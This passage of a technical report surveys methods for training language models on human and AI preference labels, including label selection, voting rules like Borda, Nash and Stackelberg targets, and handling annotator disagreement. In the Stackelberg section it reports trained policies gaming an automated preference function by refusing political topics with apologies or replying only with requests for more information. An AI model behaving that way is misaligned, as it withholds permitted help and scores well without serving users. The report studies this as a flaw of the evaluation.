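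WAPA multiplies this error by two weights. One is larger for members of any group the developer wants to favour, and the other is larger for people whose preferences the data currently represent badly. In the main setting, a person with an accuracy score of 0.77 gets 1.6 times the weight of a person with 0.87. After each purchase, WAPA updates that person's score, so their priority falls as their labels accumulate. Ding and colleagues prove that buying the most valuable label at each step maximises the estimated total benefit.

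When Ding and colleagues bought labels for 20% of the comparisons, choosing them with WAPA removed 46% of the prediction error on their African profiles, while choosing them at random removed about 20%. They then trained policies with DPO, using the purchased labels where they had them and the small model's probabilities elsewhere. The policies trained with WAPA's choices recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels, compared with 40% to 49% when labels were chosen by uncertainty.

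The gap was probably only one or two points on a 100-point scale of predictive accuracy, since the strongest competing method recovered 50% to 59% of it and was 0.3 to 0.5 points behind WAPA. The choice of whom to favour changed the trained policies' scores by at most 0.13 points in the two datasets tested, so most of the benefit came from finding comparisons that the AI got wrong.

The "human" labels were again synthetic. Ding and colleagues took them from a dataset of invented people and revealed them as if someone had answered. The method treats a purchased label as error-free, which is reasonable for an invented person with fixed tastes but not for real people, who may answer differently next week. In a small test, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited a given profile. WAPA's mean rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random labels and 2.31 for the full set of true labels,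 although the policy trained on the full set ranked first more often.

### Human examples as a guide for AI judges

A human label can be more useful if the AI judge sees it before labelling similar pairs. Liu and colleagues used this idea to clean 40 million preference pairs from public datasets for training reward models. Annotators first labelled a "gold" set, following written guidelines for each pair and using search engines and AI tools. The team then tested a reward model trained on AI labels on this set. Where the model failed, the pipeline searched for similar unlabelled pairs, and AI judges labelled those after reading up to eight human-labelled examples. After eight rounds, reward models and AI judges filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human help.

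To check the labels, Liu and colleagues had the gold set labelled again in four ways and measured agreement with the original human labels:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The examples came from the same gold set as the test pairs, so close duplicates may have raised the results in the last row slightly. The effect on the reward models is harder to dismiss. After eight rounds, models trained on human-guided data averaged 79.0 on a group of benchmarks, compared with 74.2 for models trained on data filtered only by AI. When Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels their pipeline flagged as wrong, the human-guided score rose to 83.0, while the AI-only score barely changed.

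How the annotators worked mattered as much as the fact that they were human. In a smaller experiment, annotators improved the reward model by 3.2 points when they had the guidelines and tools, but by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses. Much of their contribution was researching which answer was correct.

This makes the method suitable for teaching one standard but poor at recording disagreement. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those with no clear winner. The later filter kept labels that agreed with a reward model trained on the gold set and could reverse those that didn't. If 40% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, such a filter may well treat their votes as mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may fail to capture minority preferences.

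### Why pooling can fail where targeted labels help

In Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, the human labels covered different prompts and responses from the synthetic ones, so they couldn't reveal the AI judge's mistakes. The human-labelled data also introduced its own writing style into the first stage of training. The targeted methods instead use human labels to measure the judge's bias, replace its worst predictions or give it examples to follow.

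Pooling isn't always harmful, however. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO on pooled labels also improved as the share of target labels rose from 5% to 30%. The target labels replaced AI labels on a fixed set of prompts, and the AI judge was so biased that almost any replacement helped. Pooling probably does the most damage when the two sources differ in both their text and their labels.

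This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The targeted methods mostly had synthetic targets, and Skywork's gains were in reward models. Banerjee and colleagues leave the use of small amounts of targeted human data to future work. A direct test would be cheap. People would relabel about a thousand of Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic helpfulness pairs for \$1,300, and people would then judge a corrected policy against the purely synthetic one.

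### Deciding what to buy

The purpose of the policy comes first, because it determines what counts as an error. If there is one standard to meet, such as factual accuracy, a label that departs from it is a mistake. If the policy should reflect how a population divides, the dissenting labels are the data. The table assumes \$1.30 per human label:

| Human labelling budget | One standard for everyone | Reflecting how people divide |
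|---|---|---|
| Under \$1,000 | Train on AI labels, and use the human labels to check the judge | The same, but make no claim about minorities |
| \$1,000 to \$10,000 | Correct the AI labels with a random human sample, then relabel pairs on which models disagree | Buy several votes per pair on a few hundred pairs, and use them to calibrate the judge's probabilities |
| Over \$10,000 | Try human training data on the policy's own responses, next to a policy trained on AI labels | Make human labels with annotator IDs the main data, and buy first from the people whom AI predicts worst |

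A few hundred dollars' worth of AI labels is enough in any of these cases, because the policies trained on them stopped improving at about that level of spending.

The random sample and the targeted sample have to stay separate. Pairs chosen because models disagree on them contain more errors than usual, so a developer who used them to estimate the judge's bias would overcorrect. In Formenti and colleagues' data, the most disputed tenth of pairs would overstate the overall error rate by two thirds. The random sample should also have one label on each of many pairs, because one label on each of 400 pairs gives a better estimate of the judge's average bias than four labels on each of 100. Finding out whether people are divided on a pair instead requires several labels on that pair.

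With \$5,000, for example, a developer could buy 1,000 labels on random pairs and five votes on each of 200 disputed pairs, spending \$1,300 on each set. The remaining \$2,400 would pay for about 1,850 votes on the finished policy's responses, roughly the number needed to detect an improvement when people prefer the better response by only 60–40.

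## Choosing what the policy should aim for when annotators disagree

Suppose someone asks an AI model to draft a reply to a rude email. Response A is firm, B is friendly, and C is a single polite line. So many people have compared every pair that sampling error no longer matters, and each person has a stable ranking:

- 40% rank the replies A, B, C;
- 35% rank them B, C, A;
- 25% rank them C, A, B.

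A developer who knew all this would still have to decide which reply the policy should write. Three targets that researchers have proposed for language models lead to three different replies here. Collecting more votes wouldn't help the developer choose among them, because the preference matrix is already exact.

### Three answers from the same votes

Everyone except the 35% who rank B first prefers A to B, so that preference probability is 0.65. The other entries follow in the same way:

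| | A | B | C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.517 |
| **B** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.533 |
| **C** | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.450 |

The majorities form a cycle: 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

A response's row average is its Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to one drawn at random from the candidates. B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs also ranks B first, with scores of about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C. These scores imply that 52% of people prefer B to A, but 65% actually prefer A.

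The Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.25 between B and C, 0.10 between C and A, and 0.15 between A and B, so it produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

Stackelberg learning trains a leader to respond first and a follower to beat that response after seeing it. The leader therefore does best by choosing the response with the highest worst-case win rate. A wins at least 40% of the time against any rival, B at least 35% and C at least 25%, so the leader picks A.

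| Target | Without a penalty | With a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | Always B | A 33%, B 65%, C 2% |
| Nash policy | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 44%, B 32%, C 24% |
| Stackelberg leader | Always A | A 57%, B 32%, C 11% |

The last column assumes a reference policy that produces each reply equally often. The same penalty restrains the Bradley–Terry policy less because its scores are log-odds, but all three policies still differ a lot.

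### Borda count and the choice of pairs

The link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count comes from the condition for a best fit. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws both responses in a pair. At the best fit, changing one response's score a little no longer improves the predictions, which happens when its predicted average win rate equals its real one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

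The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. DPO fits the same predictions with $\beta h(y)$ in place of the score, so with enough data it gives the largest boost over the reference policy to the response with the highest Borda count.

The Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers. B wins here because 75% of people rank it first or second, compared with 65% for A and 60% for C. Critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

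A more practical objection is that the winner depends on which responses the developer happens to sample. In the email example, C makes up a third of the sampled responses. If its share drops below 30%, A overtakes B, and adding a paraphrase of A to the three candidates is enough to cause that drop. If A makes up 60% of the samples, B 10% and C 30%, C wins. Even unlimited votes wouldn't help, because changing the sample changes the Borda count itself.

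In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how often the sampling distribution affects Borda rankings, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They used respondents' choices to estimate how much each group valued each answer option, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could change the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These figures depend on the statistical model used to estimate the values as well as on people's answers.

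Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair gives the policy another target. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by how many majorities they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the email example, each reply wins one majority, so all three tie.

### Why votes can't reveal average utility

Rankings alone may not determine which policy gives people the most benefit on average, because they don't show how much more people value one reply than another. Suppose each person's favourite reply is worth 1 to them and their least favourite 0. With the same votes, the reply with the highest average then depends on how much people value their middle reply. If it is worth 0.5 to everyone, B has the highest average, at 0.55. If it is worth nothing, A has the highest, at 0.40. If it is worth 0.9 to the people who rank B first and 0.1 to everyone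 else, C has the highest, at about 0.57.

In this example each person always votes the same way, so the votes contain nothing about strength of preference. Real people are less consistent when they care less, but that doesn't solve the problem. Imagine two populations choosing between A and B, where each person's chance of picking A is $\sigma$ of the utility difference:

| | Utility difference in favour of A | Votes for A | Average difference |
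|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform population** | 0.41 for everyone | 60% | +0.41 |
| **Divided population** | 1.39 for three quarters, −6 for one quarter | 60% | −0.46 |

Anonymous votes would split 60–40 in both populations, however many were collected, yet A is better on average in the uniform population and worse in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that anonymous labels can't identify the ranking by average utility when there are at least two responses and two types of people.

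DPO's derivation assumes that this obstacle doesn't exist. It treats the population as one person, so it takes the share of votes to be $\sigma$ of the average utility difference. When people differ, the share is instead the average of $\sigma$ of each person's utility difference. DPO fits its scores to those shares, so it produces the Borda order.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first.

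### What labels linked to annotators add

We can distinguish the two 60–40 populations by having each person judge the pair twice, as in the repeat-label test described earlier. In the uniform population, 36% of people would choose A both times, compared with 48% in the divided one.

Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. They train a model on pairs of labels from the same annotator, which may concern different prompts, so nobody has to see the same comparison twice. From this model they estimate $V$, the variance of the utility difference across people. Where ordinary DPO predicts that a response wins with probability $\sigma(d)$, the corrected version predicts

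$$\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,V$$

Here $d = \beta\,(h(y) - h(y'))$, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, and the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average utility. A correction stronger than the theory recommends worked even better. The formula is an approximation, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

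An exact method exists if someone from every type labels every pair, but it wastes data. The odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B equal the exponential of their summed utility differences, so the average difference can be estimated from unanimous votes alone. Shirali and colleagues derive a loss that uses only those votes. They also prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. If ten types each independently chose A with probability 0.6, they would all agree on only 0.6% of pairs.

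They tested this loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's implied ranking agreed with average utility on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous labels. To get unanimous labels, they drew new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so their method used more votes than DPO.

Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method, in which the developer trains a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averages the rewards, relabels the pairs with the average and runs ordinary DPO. This uses all the labels but requires knowing each annotator's type. Halpern and colleagues report theoretical results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of types, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

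### What the Nash policy guarantees

Besides being unbeaten on average, the Nash policy doesn't depend on which pairs the developer sampled. Exact duplicates don't affect it either. If the developer adds a copy of A, the two copies together still get half the probability. Halpern and colleagues warn that this doesn't extend to near-duplicates, which can change the policy no matter how small the difference is.

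It has a guarantee on average utility too, although votes can't identify the best policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method by its distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by what the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and assume that a person picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\eta \times \text{difference})$, where a higher $\eta$ means more consistent choices. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

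$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The Nash policy attains this bound given enough data. At $\eta = 5$ the bound is 2.53, so the policy always delivers at least 39% of the best average utility. For large $\eta$, the worst-case distortion of Bradley–Terry reward training is at least twice as high, even without a limit on KL divergence. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or be unbounded if the responses in a pair aren't sampled independently. These results apply to the least favourable population, so they don't show which method would serve an ordinary one better.

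The most obvious objection to the Nash policy is that it answers at random. Two people who ask it to write the same email may get different replies for reasons unrelated to either of them, which is awkward where consistency matters.

It can also raise an option's probability when that option loses support. Suppose 5% of the population change their ranking from C, A, B to A, C, B. C has lost support and gained none, yet its probability rises from 30% to 33%, because the margin between C and A has shrunk and C's own probability depends on the margin between A and B.

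When there is a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy stops randomising and always produces that response. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if people split 51–49 between two responses, both the Nash policy and a reward-maximising one always produce the majority's choice. A shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. A penalty gives the minority's choice some probability, as earlier examples showed, but that probability depends on the penalty and the reference policy, not on the size of the minority.

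### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the preference game but have the players move in turn. The leader's policy is $\pi$, and the follower's policy $\omega$ depends on the response $y$ that the leader has just given:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

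The full objective adds a KL penalty for each player, which makes the solution unique. Without the penalties, the leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower sees the leader's response before answering it.

In the email example, the follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. Pásztor and colleagues suggest using this to serve someone who rejects an answer and asks for another. The leader's answer, A, is the favourite of 40% of people. After one step by the follower, 65% have seen their favourite, and after two steps everyone has. With one, two and three independent samples from the Nash policy, the figures are about 35%, 55% and 69%. But the follower works through all the options only because they form a cycle. If A were a Condorcet winner, the follower's best answer to A would be A again, and someone who disliked A would never see anything else.

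The leader's caution can also lead it to make the odd choice of a reply that loses to all the others. Suppose 48% of people rank a fourth reply, D, first and 52% rank it last, while A, B and C form a cycle in which each majority is two to one. D loses every comparison, but only by 52–48, whereas A, B and C each lose one comparison by two to one. The leader therefore picks D, which the Nash policy would never produce.

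Pásztor and colleagues train a language model this way by using it in both roles. The model answers a prompt as the leader, then writes a second answer as the follower when given the first and instructed to improve it. A preference function compares the two answers. Training makes the leader's answers harder to beat and the follower's more likely to win, with the follower's part weighted five times as heavily as the leader's in the main experiment.

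### What the Stackelberg experiments measured

The main experiments used preferences from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues treated each attribute as a separate annotator. They trained a reward model for each, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better, and defined the probability that one response is preferred to another as the share of the five models that scored it at least as high.

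This preference function often produced cycles. Pásztor and colleagues collected 20 responses to each validation prompt, five from each of four models, and found at least one cycle on 57% of prompts. They counted almost 19 million cycles, nearly all of them on the 2.5% of prompts that had a thousand or more.

These cycles, like those built from UltraFeedback's ratings, weren't observed among people, since nobody asked how a person would weigh the five attributes. Some may also come from errors by the reward models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and on held-out data the models predicted the better-rated response 78% of the time for verbosity and 65% for complexity, but only 59% to 61% for the other three attributes. The experiment can't show how often annotators' majority preferences form cycles, or whether the leader's answer would satisfy more people than the Nash policy's.

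The same preference function supplied the win rates. The baselines were a policy trained to maximise reward and one trained with Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues. Starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leader beat the original model in 73.4% of comparisons and the reward-trained policy in 61.3%. The follower beat them in 80.0% and 65.6%. Against the Nash baseline, the results depended on the size of the starting model:

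| Starting model | Leader against Nash | Follower against Nash | Follower against leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

With the two larger models, the leader clearly lost to the Nash policy's single answer, and the follower needed a second attempt to match it. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped, and that a different weighting might improve the leader but weaken the follower.

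The follower learned to improve answers in a way the other policies had not. When it was given an answer from the Nash policy to improve, its version was preferred 60.0% of the time. When the Nash policy was asked to improve its own answers, its versions were preferred only 49.3% of the time, so a simple instruction to do better wasn't enough.

A win rate under this preference function may be a poor measure of what people prefer, since two policies that human readers would surely have rejected scored well on it. The reward-trained policy had collapsed into apologising and declining to discuss politics, yet it beat the original model in 59% of comparisons. Two of the five "annotators" preferred the apology most of the time because it was short and simple. A 1.5B leader trained with equal weights reached 85% against its starting model by replying to every prompt with a brief request for more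 information.

In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter AI judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 35.0% for the leader, 44.6% for the follower and 33.4% for a DPO model built from the same starting point. Without the correction, the DPO model did best, with 40.2% against 25.6% for the leader and 34.5% for the follower. The follower was also less accurate than the DPO model at obeying checkable instructions (61.9% against 75.2%). This test had no Nash baseline, and an AI judge again scored the AlpacaEval answers.

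### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues propose that a policy should produce each response about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise votes don't reveal these shares directly, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks A first prefers A to each alternative, so their share can't exceed A's lowest preference probability:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

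In the email example, the limits are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 1, so the policy reproduces the three groups' shares exactly. For the five annotators in the tomato example, the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. The policy assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 to A, B and C, although the true shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In general, each group gets at least its share divided by the sum of the limits. With $M$ responses, no method that uses only pairwise preferences can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in every population.

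Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee each group some part of its proportional share and always choose a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. They add a setting that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest limits. At its maximum, this setting selects the response whose worst result is best, which is also what the unpenalised Stackelberg leader chooses.

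In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy beat a uniformly random one in only 59.9% of comparisons, compared with 77.8% for the reward-maximising policy and 77.1% for the Nash policy. But under the proportional policy, the worst-represented group got 49% of its share, while under each of the other two, at least one group got nothing.

The effect was smaller with a language model. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on preferences that GPT-4.1 supplied for groups differing in expertise or preferred style. When the groups differed in preferred style, the worst-represented group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO. When they differed in expertise, it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. These numbers are noisy because GPT-4.1 also decided which group each response suited.

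Two features limit the method's use for text. It uses only first choices, so a reply that 25% of people love and 75% find offensive still appears a quarter of the time. Its output also depends on how many versions of an answer are among the candidates. Adding a paraphrase of A that everyone likes as much as A raises the combined probability of the two versions from 40% to 57%.

### Different policies for different people

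If the developer could tell which group a user belonged to, everyone in the email example could have their favourite reply. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash approach to policies that depend on the user's group. If the groups don't overlap, this means solving one game per group. But a real user may belong to several groups, such as parents and coffee experts, so the algorithm keeps a policy for each group, blends the policies for all the user's groups, and updates each of those policies from the user's vote.

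The method needs only one comparison per person, but it has to know people's group memberships both in training and in use. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of its number of voters, so a group that makes up 5% of the population needs a total sample 20 times as large to reach the same accuracy as the whole population. The guarantees are also very cautious. With four responses, six groups, 95% confidence and a typical KL limit, the formula requires about two million comparisons on a single prompt to ensure that no fixed policy beats the trained one by more than 55–45 within a group that makes up 10% of the population.

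In practice the method worked with far fewer. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served of six groups, the best single policy's average rating would have been 1.08 times the group-conditioned policy's, 1.28 times the Nash policy's, and 1.12 times that of an untrained policy that chose each coffee with equal probability. Training one Nash policy for everyone therefore left the worst-served group worse off than no training. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, which may have made their method look better than it is. Choosing a coffee is also much simpler than writing an answer.

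Personal policies go further by treating each user as different. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that assume people's tastes vary along a few shared dimensions and use a handful of comparisons to estimate where a new user falls on them. These methods avoid training a separate model for each user, which would require more labels than each person provides. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a policy fitted to one person may narrow the information that person sees and reinforce their existing views.

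### Matching the target to the disagreement

If annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes, there is a right answer, so a single score per response fits the problem well. The developer should spend money on better labels before choosing a target. A proportional policy is a poor choice because if 25% of annotators missed a false statement and ranked that response first, the policy would repeat the falsehood up to a quarter of the time.

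When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a group or personal policy is the better choice if the system can learn what the user wants or ask. If it can't, the Borda winner is a reasonable default as long as most people find it acceptable, which the developer can check with the extra question described earlier. The developer should also fix the mix of sampled responses in advance and remove near-duplicates, so that the winner doesn't depend on accidents of sampling. For drafts and other tasks where users often ask for another version, a follower trained to offer a different kind of answer may be more useful than any single target.

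When values conflict, every target favours some people over others. The Nash policy follows the majority, however narrow, the proportional policy leaves each user's answer to chance, and average utility gives the most weight to those with the strongest feelings. Average utility also doesn't account for fairness. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Shirali and colleagues, who recommend average utility, acknowledge that the choice is social and political. The developer should therefore state the target and the reason for it, and say which limits on the policy's behaviour annotators' preferences can't override.

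The developer can also add a new response that sets out the competing positions fairly, and ask the same annotators to compare it with each of the others. If a majority preferred it in every comparison, the unpenalised Nash policy and the Stackelberg leader would both choose it.

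## Training on labels that disagree

Once the target is settled, the developer has to turn conflicting votes into a training signal. The developer first chooses whether to train on the majority's verdict, on every vote, or on the share of votes each response received. The developer can then trust some annotators more than others, give more weight to strong preferences, drop disputed items, or train against a range of preference matrices consistent with the votes. If training runs in several rounds, the effects of small choices about sampling and the reference policy can accumulate.

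### Three ways to use a 3–1 vote

Suppose three of four annotators prefer response A to response B. Let $m = \beta\,(h(A) - h(B))$, so that $\sigma(m)$ is the preference probability implied by the policy. DPO can use the majority's choice, the four votes as separate examples, or the vote share of 0.75 as a soft target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{majority}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = -3\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$$

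$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -0.75\log\sigma(m) - 0.25\log\sigma(-m)$$

The gradient with respect to $m$ determines which way a training step moves the policy. A negative gradient makes A more probable relative to B.

| Labels | Gradient | At the start, $\sigma(m) = 0.5$ | At $\sigma(m) = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | $\sigma(m) - 1$ | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Separate, each vote for A | $\sigma(m) - 1$ | −0.50 | −0.25 |
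| Separate, the vote for B | $\sigma(m)$ | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Soft | $\sigma(m) - 0.75$ | −0.25 | 0 |

With the majority label, the gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps moving the policy towards A. With separate labels, the gradient from the single vote for B grows as the policy moves towards A, and at a probability of 0.75 for A it cancels the gradient from the other three votes. Training on the soft target stops at the same point.

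For an item with four votes, the separate loss is four times the soft loss, so the item counts four times as much as an item with one vote unless the developer rescales it. The separate loss is also noisier, because a training step that contains only one of the four votes may move the model in the wrong direction. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on randomly drawn votes has the same objective on average as training on vote shares, but with extra variance that is largest where annotators disagree most.

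They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by many people. They mainly measured log loss against the full distribution of people's answers, where lower is better. Training on majority labels gave a loss of 0.728, training on vote shares gave 0.510, and training on a new randomly drawn vote for each picture in every pass gave 0.505. When only five votes per picture were available, drawn votes did slightly better than vote shares (0.560 against 0.586). But the training made 200 passes over the pictures, and keeping each drawn vote for 50 passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669. Preference training often makes only one to three passes, so drawing one vote per pair in each pass would leave most of the votes unused. Soft targets, or all the votes as separate examples, are safer there.

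The best evidence from people's judgments of language models comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with DPO. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating for each response. The full dataset was also about three times as large (5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses), which may explain part of the gain. This result measures toxicity, not how closely the models reflect disagreement among people.

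*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines hate-speech labels and warns that preference training faces the same problem of encoding only the majority's judgment. Majority voting also has a practical problem. When the votes split evenly, as those of MultiPref's two experts often do, a tie-breaking rule decides the label. Jha notes that MultiPref's labels favour the second response by 1.78 to 1, so always breaking ties the same way could strengthen or weaken that imbalance.

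Soft targets need a rule for ties too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie in MultiPref as half a vote for each response, whereas *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) leaves out votes for a tie. If two people choose A, one chooses B and one calls a tie, the first rule gives a target of 0.625 for A and the second gives 0.667. Counting ties is better when the developer wants the policy to learn a weaker preference if some annotators are indifferent.

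With only four votes, a soft target can also be the same as a majority label. If 80% of people prefer A, all four annotators choose A 41% of the time, which gives a target of 1 instead of 0.8. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side, so that a 4–0 split gives a target of 0.83 and a 3–1 split gives 0.67.

When each pair has only one label, all three losses are the same. Label smoothing replaces every target of 1 with a fixed lower value such as 0.9, whether or not annotators would disagree about the pair. In tests in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), DPO with label smoothing beat plain DPO in only 3 of 21 combinations of model and test set. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) suggests getting a soft score from an AI judge instead. The judge's scores would first need to be calibrated against human votes, as described earlier.

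### Estimating which annotators to trust

Vote shares count everyone equally, including people who click at random. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each annotator's reliability during training instead. They assume that every pair has one true preference and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$. Nobody observes the true preference, so the method alternates between guessing which labels are correct and learning from those guesses:

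1. Give every annotator a starting reliability, 0.9 in the main experiments.
2. For each label, take the probability $p$ that the current policy assigns to the annotator's choice being the better one, and calculate the confidence that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

3. Train the policy with DPO, using $w$ as the soft target for the annotator's choice.
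4. Move each annotator's reliability towards the average confidence in that person's labels, then return to step 2.

On the 3–1 vote, $p = 0.5$ before the policy has learned anything, so every label gets a confidence of 0.9. Once the policy gives A a probability of 0.8, the three labels for A have a confidence of 0.97 and the label for B has 0.69. If all four reliabilities stayed at 0.9, training would settle at a probability of 0.81 for A, compared with 0.75 for ordinary soft targets. The method moves the policy further towards the majority because it treats part of the disagreement as error.

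This helps if the dissenting vote was a mistake. Cao and colleagues give an example of a label that was almost certainly a mistake. The prompt asked for a single category number. One response gave the right number and a sentence of explanation, but the other, which continued with a series of unrelated problems, was labeled as better. RE-PO's confidence in that label was 0.037. Cao and colleagues also reversed labels at random in a controlled test, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones.

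But a minority taste can look just like error. Suppose an annotator prefers short answers and the policy gives long ones a 0.9 probability of being preferred. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, their label for a short answer gets a confidence of 0.5. If they labelled only such pairs, fully updating their reliability each round would lower that confidence to 0.1 in the next round and 0.01 in the one after. The policy would then train on the vote as if the annotator had chosen the long answer. Real annotators also label pairs on which they agree with the majority, so their reliability would still fall, but usually by less.

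Without repeat labels, the votes may not show whether annotators labeled carefully but have different preferences, or share the same preferences but made mistakes. RE-PO could fit either explanation. Cao and colleagues prove that its estimates of annotator reliability converge to the true values, but only if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences.

They tested RE-PO on MultiPref, in whose training data they count 227 annotators, although other descriptions of the dataset give 189. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

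| Starting model | Judge | Plain DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Standard AlpacaEval 2 judge | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Standard AlpacaEval 2 judge | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 30.2% | 32.9% |

Most annotators ended with a reliability near 1, but a tail ended much lower, whatever the starting value. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy, but did not report following up with them or testing whether their disagreement with the majority was consistent. AI judges supplied all the scores in the table. A policy that no longer reflected a minority's preferences could still score well, because none of these judges represents that minority.

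It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing who gave each label. RE-PO raised Mistral's score by 7.0 points and Llama's by 3.3 on AI-labelled data without annotator IDs, where it estimated a single reliability for the whole dataset. The gain also depended on the starting reliability. Mistral scored 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9 and about 31% with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, compared with 28.5% for plain DPO. In Cho and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, RE-PO did worse than plain DPO on six of seven test sets.

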